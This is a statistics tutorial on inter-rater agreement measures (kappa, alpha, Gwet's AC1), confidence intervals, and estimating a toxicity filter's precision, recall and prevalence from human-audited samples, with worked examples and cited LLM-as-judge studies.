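The charity now has verdicts from three independent raters and its filter's decisions on the same 500 sentences. It first compares the raters with one another, then the filter with the raters. The same formulas work for both comparisons. The formulas differ mainly in how much agreement they attribute to chance. When toxic items are rare, the choice of formula can change the result from 0.11 to 0.89 on the same data.

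### Five measures and what each treats as chance

Percent agreement, written $p_o$, is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For three or more raters, researchers often average it over every pair, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the items on which everyone agrees. Neither method corrects for agreement by chance. If three raters split 2–1 on 100 of 500 sentences and agree on the rest, agreement is 80% by the stricter method and 87% averaged over pairs, because one pair in three agrees on each split sentence.

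Most corrected measures have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The top line is the agreement beyond chance and the bottom line is the most there could have been. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at exactly the chance level gives 0.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Its chance term is

$$p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that each rater puts in category $c$. Chance here means that both raters keep their own rates of saying "bad" and "good" but hand out the verdicts without regard to the item. The charity's filter rejected 20% of the audited sentences and its raters called 18% bad, so $p_e = 0.2 \times 0.18 + 0.8 \times 0.82 = 0.692$. Observed agreement was 0.86, which makes kappa 0.168/0.308, or 0.55. A filter that kept everything would have a kappa of exactly 0.

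Fleiss's kappa allows more raters. If $n$ people rate each item and $n_{ij}$ of them put item $i$ in category $j$, the agreement on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

and $p_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. A 3–2 vote, like the one on the Polish neighbours, gives $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/20 = 0.4$. The chance term is $p_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all verdicts, from all raters together, that fall in category $j$. Pooling the raters like this ignores differences between their individual rates, which Cohen's formula keeps. It rarely matters much. The statistician Kilem Gwet gives an invented example in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* (2014), where two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases but put 55 and 40 of them in the first category. Cohen's kappa is 0.51, and pooling the rates gives 0.50.

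Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a formula equivalent to

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x,x'} o_{xx'}\,\delta(x,x')}{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{x,x'} M_x M_{x'}\,\delta(x,x')}$$

Here $M$ is the number of verdicts on items that at least two people rated, and $M_x$ is how many of those verdicts are $x$. The count $o_{xx'}$ is how often $x$ and $x'$ occur together on one item, scaled so that an item with three verdicts adds three to the total. The function $\delta$ is the size of a disagreement. For unordered categories, it is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they don't. Chance means drawing two verdicts at random from all the verdicts, regardless of who gave them.

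*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that with complete data and unordered categories, alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small-sample correction, the $M-1$. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, equates two-rater alpha with Cohen's kappa. This isn't quite right, because alpha pools the raters' category rates and Cohen's kappa doesn't.

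Gwet's AC1 rests on a different account of guessing. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* (2014), Gwet argues that raters have good reasons for their verdicts on easy items and guess only on hard ones, so only the hard ones can produce agreement by chance. If raters guess by flipping a fair coin, half of those guesses will match. Nobody can see which items a rater guessed on, so Gwet approximates their share from the verdicts. For two categories the share is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average rate at which the raters say "toxic". Halving it gives

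$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

for $q$ categories.

| Measure | Treats as chance | Raters | Missing verdicts | Ordered scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | Two, or an average over pairs | Only pairs that exist | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Unrelated verdicts at each rater's own rates | Two | No | In a weighted version |
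| Fleiss's kappa | Unrelated verdicts at pooled rates | Any fixed number per item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Random draws from all verdicts | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coin flips on hard items | Two or more | Yes | In a version called AC2 |

If all three of the charity's raters judge every sentence, Fleiss's kappa and alpha will be almost identical. If one rater falls ill halfway through, the charity would have to drop every sentence that rater missed to calculate Fleiss's kappa, but alpha can still use the other two raters' verdicts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* because there were so many coefficients that researchers didn't know which to choose.

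Alpha also suits a scale such as 0 for harmless, 1 for borderline and 2 for toxic. If $\delta$ is the squared difference, a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1. Weighting disagreements by size can change alpha a great deal. On one set of ratings that Gwet analyses, alpha is 0.48 if all disagreements count equally and 0.75 if smaller ones count less. The raters are no more reliable in the second case, so a report should give the weights, and the team should choose them before it sees the data.

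### Two tables with 90% agreement

Suppose two raters judge 1,000 sentences, about half of them toxic:

| | Rater 2: toxic | Rater 2: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: toxic | 450 | 50 |
| Rater 1: fine | 50 | 450 |

They then judge another 1,000, from a batch in which toxicity is rare:

| | Rater 2: toxic | Rater 2: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: toxic | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: fine | 50 | 890 |

They agree on 900 sentences each time.

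| | Balanced batch | Rare toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "toxic" | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on "fine" | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the second batch, each rater called 60 of the 1,000 sentences toxic. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would both have said "toxic" about 3.6 times and "fine" about 883.6 times, for a total of 887.2 agreements. They actually agreed 900 times, which is 12.8 more than chance out of a possible 112.8, or 0.11. In the balanced batch, they would agree only 500 times by chance, so the same 900 agreements are 400 more than chance out of a possible 500, or 0.8.

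Alpha is again 0.11. Of the 2,000 verdicts, 120 are "toxic" and 1,880 are "fine", so two verdicts picked at random would differ 11.29% of the time. The raters differed 10% of the time, which gives $1 - 0.1/0.1129 = 0.11$. For AC1, the chance term is $2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.113$, and the result is $0.787/0.887 = 0.89$.

Agreement on one class is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of items both raters put in the class, $b$ is the number only the first rater put there, and $c$ is the number only the second rater put there. For "toxic" in the second batch it is 20/120, so when one rater calls a sentence toxic, the other agrees one time in six. Raw agreement stays high because nearly all of it is on sentences that neither rater flagged.

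An audit form with many boxes inflates raw agreement in the same way. Menzner and Leidner had three people mark news sentences for 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first person chose two types and the others chose entirely different ones. Agreement on that sentence was still 89%, because all three left most of the boxes empty.

### Is the low kappa a flaw?

Gwet regards a very low kappa beside very high raw agreement as a defect in the formula. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement would be accurate if all the raters' verdicts were unrelated to the sentences, but two people who both pass "Thank you for fixing the boiler" haven't agreed by luck. On this view, kappa treats 887 agreements as chance, though most came from the raters' judgment. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet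 co-wrote, cites kappa's well-documented statistical problems and compares the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013), in *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*, also discuss 13 paradoxes and nine other abnormalities in intercoder reliability measures. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since then. In simulations that Menzner and Leidner cite, AC1 also tends to vary less from sample to sample.

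Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the low kappa is appropriate because kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two raters who each call 60 of 1,000 sentences toxic can disagree on at most 120, so they must agree on at least 88%, and 90% agreement is close to that minimum.

They object that AC1's chance term is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*. In the rare batch, that term is 0.113, which is one minus kappa's chance term of 0.887. AC1 therefore rises as the classes become more lopsided, which is when high raw agreement is easiest to reach. If the two raters had assigned their 60 "toxic" verdicts at random, AC1 would be about 0.87. If they had never flagged the same sentence, it would still be 0.86. The approximation behind AC1 is also odd in the balanced batch, where $4\pi(1-\pi)$ equals 1 and the formula implies that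 the raters guessed on every item.

Vach and Gerke make the stronger argument for filter audits. The charity's filter has an AC1 of 0.80 against its raters, and a filter that kept every sentence would have an AC1 of 0.78. Because AC1 barely separates the two, it is of little use for deciding whether to trust a filter. Kappa separates them clearly, with values of 0.55 and 0.

But the critics are right that kappa doesn't measure how good the raters are. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of toxic sentences and wrongly flag 5% of fine ones, with independent mistakes. If half the batch is toxic, their kappa is 0.72. If 2% is toxic, it falls to 0.23, though their skill hasn't changed. Their labels are worse, however, because nearly three quarters of the sentences each rater flags are now fine. Kappa is still relevant to the charity because it describes the labels, and the charity is about to score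 its filter against labels.

A low kappa can also mean that the sample contains too few bad items to be informative. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), pairs of annotators checked the output of a system that analyses social media comments about AI harms. Kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave the most common verdict every time. The paper attributes this to the prevalence problem and relies on raw agreement and AC1, which stayed high. That annotator may have been right every time, but someone clicking the same button without reading would have produced identical figures. Distinguishing between the two would require more bad items.

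Menzner and Leidner advise teams to name their main measure in advance, to report raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative measure, and to look at agreement on positives and negatives separately. They don't say which measure is best. For a toxicity audit, the agreement of 0.17 on "toxic" is probably the most useful number in the table, because readers can understand it without accepting a theory of how raters guess.

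### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values of 0 or below are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter. He advises relying on data at 0.800 or above, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discarding data below 0.667. Gunturi and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.64 for replies to stereotypes, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but, if treated as an alpha, would be too low for even a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's.

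Both scales are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that theirs was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still thought it useful. Krippendorff's has a better rationale because he ties the minimum to how serious a wrong conclusion would be, but this means 0.800 can't be right for every use. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics, where people use hand-labelled data quite differently from how content analysts used it in the 1970s. A model trained on the labels may tolerate random errors but learn systematic ones, which can be present even when kappa is high.

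Prevalence makes fixed bands even harder to defend. The two equally skilled raters above went from "substantial" to "fair" agreement only because the batch changed. James describes a proposal to replace universal thresholds with replication, so that a team would compare its agreement with the level reached when the same task is repeated.

The bands are least suitable for AC1. Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply them to it, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. Some papers still do, including *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark in which a second annotator repeated the quality checks. For surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, at the "substantial" end of a range the paper calls "substantial to near-perfect". If each check was accept or reject, those two figures imply a kappa near 0.2.

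### Confidence intervals

All these figures come from samples, so another 500 sentences would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval shows how different they could plausibly be. The bootstrap is one way to calculate it. The charity draws 500 sentences at random from its 500, allowing repeats and keeping each sentence's verdicts together, and calculates kappa for the new set. It does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappa values.

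For two raters there is also a standard large-sample formula, which puts the charity's filter at 0.45 to 0.64. Applied to the two worked tables, and to versions a tenth the size, it gives:

| | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 1,000 items | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Balanced, 100 items | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Rare toxicity, 1,000 items | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Rare toxicity, 100 items | 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.41 |

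With 100 balanced items, the team can't tell whether it has passed Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800. The estimate in the last row is even less certain, because the raters agree on only one toxic sentence. If one rater had passed that sentence, kappa would have been −0.06. A normal approximation isn't reliable with so few cases, and the bootstrap only resamples the toxic sentences already in the sample. The team would need a larger sample to estimate agreement reliably.

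James recommends intervals over p-values because p-values show only whether agreement differs from chance. In the third row, for example, a kappa of 0.11 on 1,000 items is significantly above zero even though the labels are bad.

Software can also produce the wrong confidence interval for Fleiss's kappa. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that a widely used variance formula, built into packages such as SPSS, is invalid for computing these intervals. Even a correct interval usually reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of sentences. It estimates how much the same three people would agree on more sentences, and different people might agree more or less.

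### People as the yardstick

Papers often report human-to-human agreement next to filter-to-human agreement, because the first helps readers interpret the second. A kappa of 0.55 between the filter and the raters would be disappointing if the raters reached 0.85 with one another, but if they reached only 0.58, the filter would agree with them about as well as another person would. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the language model to the pool of raters and calculates alpha for the mixed group. This works best with small groups, because even a poor model would hardly lower the result in a large one. With three people, half of the six pairs include the model, compared with 10 of 55 pairs with ten people.

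A filter can agree with the majority vote of human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, so agreement between raters is not always the ceiling that some researchers call it. Suppose half the sentences are toxic and three raters each apply the guidelines correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%, of the sentences. Their majority is right about 94% of the time, because two correct raters outvote one who is wrong. A filter that is also right 85% of the time, with its own independent mistakes, will agree with that majority on 81% of the sentences. Kappa is 0.49 between any two raters and 0.61 between the filter and the majority, though the filter is exactly as accurate as each rater. A filter that was right only 78% of the time would match the raters' agreement with each other. Averaging the raters' scores instead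 of taking a majority vote has the same effect.

This arithmetic explains the unequal comparisons in Gunturi and colleagues' study and others. The simplest fix is to compare the filter with each rater separately and average the results, which in this example gives 74.5%, the same as the raters' average agreement with each other. Another approach, which James describes, is to measure how reliable the combined verdicts are. Here, two separate panels of three would agree on 89% of sentences, so the filter's 81% agreement with one panel is lower than a second panel's would be.

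A filter may also exceed the human figure because it is better than the human raters. One that made no mistakes would agree with the majority on 94% of the sentences. Human agreement is a useful comparison, but treating it as a limit could lead a team to dismiss a good result.

The yardstick moves if a team removes difficult items first. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, built a benchmark of factual claims in answers written by small language models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 independently labelled each claim correct or incorrect. The team kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, which left 4,873 of 6,448 answers and 61% of the claims. Two people labelled random samples from before and after this step:

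| | Sample | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before filtering | 511 claims | 0.797 |
| Two people, after filtering | About 865 claims | 0.922 |
| GPT labels and each person, after filtering | About 865 claims | 0.821 and 0.848 |

Agreement rose because the claims had become easier to agree on, not because the annotators had improved. As the paper says, the models tended to disagree on ambiguous claims, so filtering out those disagreements left clearer ones. The samples were different, but the increase is probably too large for sampling error alone. The team had already removed another source of disagreement by dropping a "neutral" label, which had caused most of the conflicts between annotators.

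The automatic labels agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other before filtering (0.797), but clearly less than the raters did after filtering (0.922). Only the second comparison is fair, because it uses the same claims. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the labels are nearly as consistent with people as people are with each other, which is a little generous. The result also applies only to the answers the researchers kept.

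### Consistent and wrong

Agreement measures show whether verdicts are reliable, meaning that other people following the same guidelines would reach the same verdicts. Validity, meaning that the verdicts capture what the team wanted to measure, is a separate matter. Artstein and Poesio (2008) make this distinction in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a standard survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics.

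Suppose the charity's guidelines say that a sentence is toxic if it contains a swear word or a direct insult. A generated message reads, "Families like theirs would be happier living among their own kind." All three raters and the filter pass it, which is correct under the guidelines. If they did the same with every sentence of this sort, kappa could be 1 both among the raters and between the raters and the filter, even though the charity was training its sorter on politely worded bigotry. Adding raters or narrowing the confidence interval wouldn't help, because the guidelines define toxicity too narrowly.

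Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that their labels are invalid. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues reject the usual view that data must be reliable before they can be valid in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. Some texts have more than one defensible reading, and two raters who choose different ones may both be right. Guidelines that forced a single answer would raise kappa but discard a valid reading. The remark about Polish neighbours may be ambiguous in this way, but raters who can't agree whether a message is a complaint probably need clearer instructions.

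Evidence that the labels are valid has to come from outside the agreement table. James suggests publishing examples of ambiguous cases and comparing the labels with an external reference. The charity could show sentences that all three raters passed to people from the groups those sentences mention. If those people object to the sentence about "their own kind", the charity needs to rewrite its definition of toxicity and have the raters start again.

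## Estimating a filter's errors from a human-checked sample

Clear guidelines and consistent raters give the charity good verdicts on the sentences people have read. How well those verdicts represent the thousands of sentences nobody has read depends on how the charity chose the sample.

Suppose the charity switches to a newer language model and generates a second batch of 10,000 sentences. The filter rejects 1,000 and keeps 9,000. For the first batch, the charity drew 500 sentences at random, and only 100 of them were rejects. This time it draws 300 from the rejected sentences and 300 from the kept ones, then shuffles them together before the raters see them.

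### Checking both piles

The raters find 6 bad sentences among the 300 kept ones (2%) and 120 among the 300 rejected ones (40%). The charity applies each rate to the pile it came from:

| | Audited | Found bad | Size of pile | Estimated bad | Estimated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 300 | 6 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| Rejected | 300 | 120 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Whole batch | 600 | 126 | 10,000 | 580 | 9,420 |

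The filter removed about 400 bad sentences and about 600 good ones, and left about 180 bad ones in. Its precision is 400/1,000, or 40%, and its recall is 400/580, or 69%. The prevalence of bad sentences is 5.8%.

The raw audit counts would give very different answers. Of the 600 audited sentences, 126 were bad, an apparent prevalence of 21%. The filter had rejected 120 of those 126, an apparent recall of 95%. Both figures are far too high because the charity read three in ten of the rejected sentences but only one in thirty of the kept ones. Each bad sentence it found in the kept pile therefore represents 30, and each one in the rejected pile represents about 3.

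If the charity had audited only the kept pile, as *Dual Optimal* did, it would know that 2% of its training data is bad, which may be enough to decide whether to train on it. But it wouldn't know that the filter had deleted 600 good sentences, or whether the filter worked better than deleting sentences at random. Suppose a batch of 10,000 sentences has 200 bad ones, and a filter deletes 1,000 sentences at random. About 20 of the deleted sentences would be bad, leaving 180 among the 9,000 kept. Raters would again expect to find 6 bad sentences in a sample of 300, even though this filter's recall is 10% and its precision 2%.

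Even with samples from both piles, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the share of bad sentences in the kept pile runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 80 to 390 sentences. Precision is fairly well known, at 35% to 46%. Recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 83%, because the estimate of 180 missed sentences is based on just six that the raters found. If the charity had drawn all 600 sentences at random from the whole batch, only about 60 would have come from the rejected pile. It would have known precision only to within 12 points, but recall slightly better. Splitting the sample evenly between the piles is therefore a good choice for a team mainly worried about losing good data.

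### How many sentences to read

Even if the raters had found no bad sentences among the 300 kept ones, the pile could still contain some. When a share $p$ of the pile is bad, the chance that 300 random sentences are all good is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a rate above 1% would probably have shown up. More generally, under the rule of three, finding no errors in $n$ random items means that the error rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For the charity, up to 90 of the 9,000 sentences could be bad. In the QUEST audit of research tasks, up to about 3% of the tasks could still have failed a criterion that all 100 inspected tasks passed. The rule also assumes that raters notice every bad item, and if they catch only half, the limit doubles.

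For planning an audit, there is a standard formula for the number of items needed to estimate a rate near $p$ to within a margin $E$:

$$n \ge \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used it to check an LLM that read facts out of generated text. Ten language models had written short stories about people, and the LLM extracted details such as each person's education, income and marijuana use. Plečko wanted the LLM's accuracy to within 5 percentage points and assumed it was at least 90%. The formula gives $1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.05^2 = 138.3$, so at least 139 items. Plečko drew 140, spread across the ten models. A human reader couldn't determine the answer for 4.9% of them, and the LLM agreed with the human on 96.4% of the rest.

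A sample of 139 items is enough for one overall estimate but not for separate estimates by model. It gives 14 items per model, and a model with no errors in 14 items could still have an error rate of around 20%. The required sample size also depends on the assumed accuracy. If Plečko had expected it to be near 50%, the formula would have required 385 items. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 139 items would be enough for ten thousand stories or ten million.

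Estimating recall requires a much larger sample because only the bad sentences count towards it. To measure a recall near 69% to within 10 points, the charity needs about 83 bad sentences. Since 5.8% of sentences are bad, it would have to read about 1,400 random sentences to find that many.

### Reading more of the doubtful items

The charity can find bad sentences faster by concentrating on doubtful ones, such as those that scored just below the toxicity threshold. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 kept sentences are doubtful. The raters read 150 of the doubtful sentences and find 21 bad ones, then read 150 of the other 8,100 and find one.

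To estimate the number of bad sentences in the pile, the charity has to weight each sampled sentence by one over its chance of being in the sample. The doubtful group contributes $900 \times 21/150 = 126$ bad sentences and the rest $8{,}100 \times 1/150 = 54$, for a total of 180. Without the weights, 22 bad sentences in 300 would give an estimate of 660. The single bad sentence found outside the doubtful group represents 54 in the pile, so finding one more or one fewer would change the total by almost a third. The charity also has to record how it chose each sentence, because nobody can work out the weights if someone picks interesting examples by hand.

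An audit at a company shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, studied synthetic questions about a telecoms database, each paired with an SQL query meant to answer it. As the last check, an LLM judge, gpt-4o-mini, decided whether each query was faithful to its question. Analysts had noticed the judge rejecting sound queries, so two of the authors labelled 234 question-query pairs, mostly ones the judge had flagged.

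The judge wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 good pairs and missed 6 of the 42 bad ones. Its agreement with the authors was barely above chance (kappa = 0.04). About two thirds of the false flags occurred because the judge treated only the codes A to D as valid and flagged the query for not excluding others, such as "E" or "z", that appeared in a preview of its results.

On a second set of 200 pairs, which the paper describes as a uniform random sample, the same judge reached a kappa of 0.42. Liu and colleagues say that the kappa of 0.04 applies only to the enriched sample. That sample was useful for finding out how the judge fails, but it can't show how often. It also made comparisons with other judges unfair, because the old judge's flags had largely determined which pairs were in it. A replacement, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.72 on the enriched sample. On the second set it scored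 0.94, compared with the old judge's 0.42, so the case for replacing the old judge doesn't depend on the enriched sample.

The authors had written the labels themselves, so they asked someone outside the project to relabel all 234 pairs without seeing the original labels or any model's verdicts. The outsider agreed with them at a kappa of 0.85. This is much better evidence than the single outsider's agreement in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, because here the outsider checked every item blind.

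The sample of 200 pairs doesn't look like a uniform random draw. Qwen labeled 40 of them unfaithful but only 10.4% of the pool, so a random draw would have contained about 21. Its labels in the sample also split into exactly 140 faithful, 20 with minor issues and 40 unfaithful, which looks more like quotas. The kappas of 0.42 and 0.94 may therefore not hold for an ordinary batch.

Weighting can correct this if the pairs were chosen at random within each group. Liu and colleagues agreed with Qwen on all 160 pairs that it passed, counting minor issues as a pass, but judged 4 of the 40 it called unfaithful to be good. Applying these rates to the pool gives $0.853 + 0.043 + 0.104 \times 0.10 = 0.906$, so they estimate that about 90.6% of the benchmark is faithful, compared with 84.3% on Qwen's raw verdicts. Most of that increase comes from counting minor issues as passes, and only one percentage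 point comes from overturning Qwen's rejections. The pool leaves out the 234 pairs with human labels. With the verdict shares for all 1,482 pairs in the benchmark, the same calculation gives about 89%.

### Two filters in a row

For PADMÉ, their dataset of paired customer-service conversations, Chang and colleagues published enough detail to assess each of the two filter models separately:

| | Pairs | Correctly labelled | Share |
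|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 73.3% |
| Rejected by the first model | 36 | 14 | 38.9% |
| Left after the first model | 114 | 96 | 84.2% |
| Rejected by the second model | 10 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Left after both | 104 | 88 | 84.6% |

The first model was clearly useful. Its 36 rejections removed 14 correct labels, whereas discarding 36 pairs at random would have removed about 26. The second model rejected ten of the remaining 114 pairs, eight with correct labels and two with incorrect ones. Discarding ten of those pairs at random would have removed 8.4 correct labels on average, so the audit provides no evidence that the second model did better than chance.

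The sample contains only ten pairs that the second model rejected, so the 95% interval for the share of those with good labels runs from about 49% to 94%. If the true share were near the lower end, the model would be worth having. Six people rated the pairs, split into two panels that saw different pairs. The second model raised label accuracy by 2.3 points on one panel's pairs and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other's. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the diminishing returns but kept the second model in the pipeline.

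The intervals for label accuracy are 66% to 80% before filtering and 76% to 90% after. They can overlap even if filtering worked, because the second group is part of the first. A better comparison is between the kept pairs, 84.6% of which had correct labels, and the rejected pairs, 47.8% of which did. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The benefit varied by criterion, though each criterion had only 50 pairs. For clarity of communication, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but filtering removed about half the pairs. For friendliness, accuracy rose only from 90% to 93%.

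These intervals assume that the human majority is right, which is doubtful here. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was only 0.35, and they were unanimous on 77 of the 150 pairs, so some of the labels counted as wrong may have been right.

The sample also differs from the finished dataset in two ways. First, Chang and colleagues spread it evenly across subject areas and criteria, which gave airline conversations too much weight. When they recalculated the accuracy with the correct proportions, it changed by less than one point. Second, all 150 audited pairs were first attempts. Whenever the filter rejected a pair, the pipeline generated a new one for the same task, up to twice, and these retries supplied 230 of the 1,000 final pairs. The filter passed 68% of first attempts, 45% of first retries and 36% of second retries, so the retried tasks were probably harder to label correctly. Reweighting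 can't correct for this difference because the sample contains no retries.

### Carrying error rates over to a new batch

Once the charity has measured its filter's error rates, it may hope to estimate the prevalence from the number of rejections, without the next audit. The usual method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

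Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $s$ the filter's recall and $c$ its specificity, the share of good items that it keeps. The filter rejects a share $s$ of the bad items and a share $1-c$ of the good ones, so its overall rejection rate is

$$r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that rejects at random. When it is 0, the formula is undefined.

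In the first audit, the charity's filter had a recall of 60/90, or 66.7%, and a specificity of 370/410, or 90.2%. The filter rejected 10% of the second batch. From these figures, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.4%, or about 43 bad sentences, but the second audit found about 580.

The filter's recall had barely changed, rising from 67% to 69%, but its specificity had risen from 90.2% to 93.6%, perhaps because the new generator wrote fewer harmless sentences that looked toxic. At the old specificity, the filter would reject nearly 10% of a batch with no toxic sentences, so the formula counts almost all of the 1,000 rejections as false alarms. When bad items are rare, a small change in specificity can cause a large error in the estimate.

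The correction assumes that a filter's chance of rejecting an item depends only on whether the item is good or bad. If so, the share of good items can differ between batches without biasing the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this using a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. Half of the answers in the test set were correct, while the share in the human-labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they tried, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But the simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, and a new generator may change them.

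PADMÉ's retries show how the assumption can fail. In the audit, the filter passed 80% of correctly labelled pairs and 40% of wrongly labelled ones. At those rates, it should pass at least 40% of any mixture, but it passed only 36% of the second retries, so the formula would give a negative share of correct labels. Either the filter's error rates were different on the harder tasks, or 40 wrongly labelled pairs were too few to measure its error rate well.

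*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper contain similar comments. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a human-labelled set. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers. The labelled set contained no such pairs, and the paper calls applying the rates to them "plausible but untested". The estimated rate of false matches is based on only three errors, so the true rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals by drawing new error rates in each of 10,000 simulated repeats.

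Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for several models introduces bias whenever the models' actual rates differ. The bias is proportional to $1/J$, so it is largest for weak judges. In one comparison of two models, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference between them and a confidence interval for that difference. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning that the rates differ, though one that includes zero doesn't prove that they match. Measuring the difference requires human labels for each model, which reduces the labeling saved by sharing error rates.

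Estimation is also a problem when a filter rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge for programs that carry out transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch. If it never raises false alarms, the formula gives a fault prevalence of zero whatever its recall. The result is the same whether the batch is clean or the judge missed every fault, and only independent human checks can distinguish the two cases.

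Even when the error rates hold, the correction may be less precise than ignoring the filter and counting the bad items in a random human-checked sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens. If half the items are bad and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance. At the second batch's prevalence of 5.8%, that threshold rises to just over 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. With the charity's filter, the corrected estimate would have about three times the variance of a human count based on the same number of labels.

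### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the filter's verdicts on the whole batch with human verdicts on a random sample from it. It starts with the filter's rejection rate and adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts in the sample:

$$\hat\pi = r_{\text{batch}} + (b_{\text{sample}} - r_{\text{sample}})$$

where $b_{\text{sample}}$ is the share that raters called bad. The filter rejected 20% of the charity's first batch. Suppose the random sample had, by luck, contained 22% rejected sentences and 19% bad ones. The estimate would be 20% + (19% − 22%), or 17%.

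This version adjusts too much if the filter is only loosely related to the human verdicts. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human count and makes a partial adjustment:

$$\hat\pi = b_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{batch}} - r_{\text{sample}}), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,J}{r(1-r)}$$

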